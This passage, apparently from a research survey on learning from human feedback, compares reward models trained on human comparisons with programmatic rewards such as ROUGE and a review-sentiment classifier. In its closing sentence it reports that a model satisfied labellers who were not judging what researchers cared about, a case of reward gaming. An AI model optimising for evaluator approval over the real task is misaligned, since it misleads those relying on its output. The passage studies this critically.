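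A few experiments keep the task fixed and change the source of the reward. The clearest are those on cheerful stories and on summaries trained against ROUGE. In both, models trained on human comparisons did better than models trained on a program's scores. But ROUGE is only a rough measure of a summary's quality, and the classifier that scored the stories was built for product reviews. The people who judged the results were also much like those who had supplied the labels. Ziegler and colleagues call such an evaluation "perilous", because a model can satisfy labellers who aren't judging what the researchers care about, as happened in their own summarisation task.
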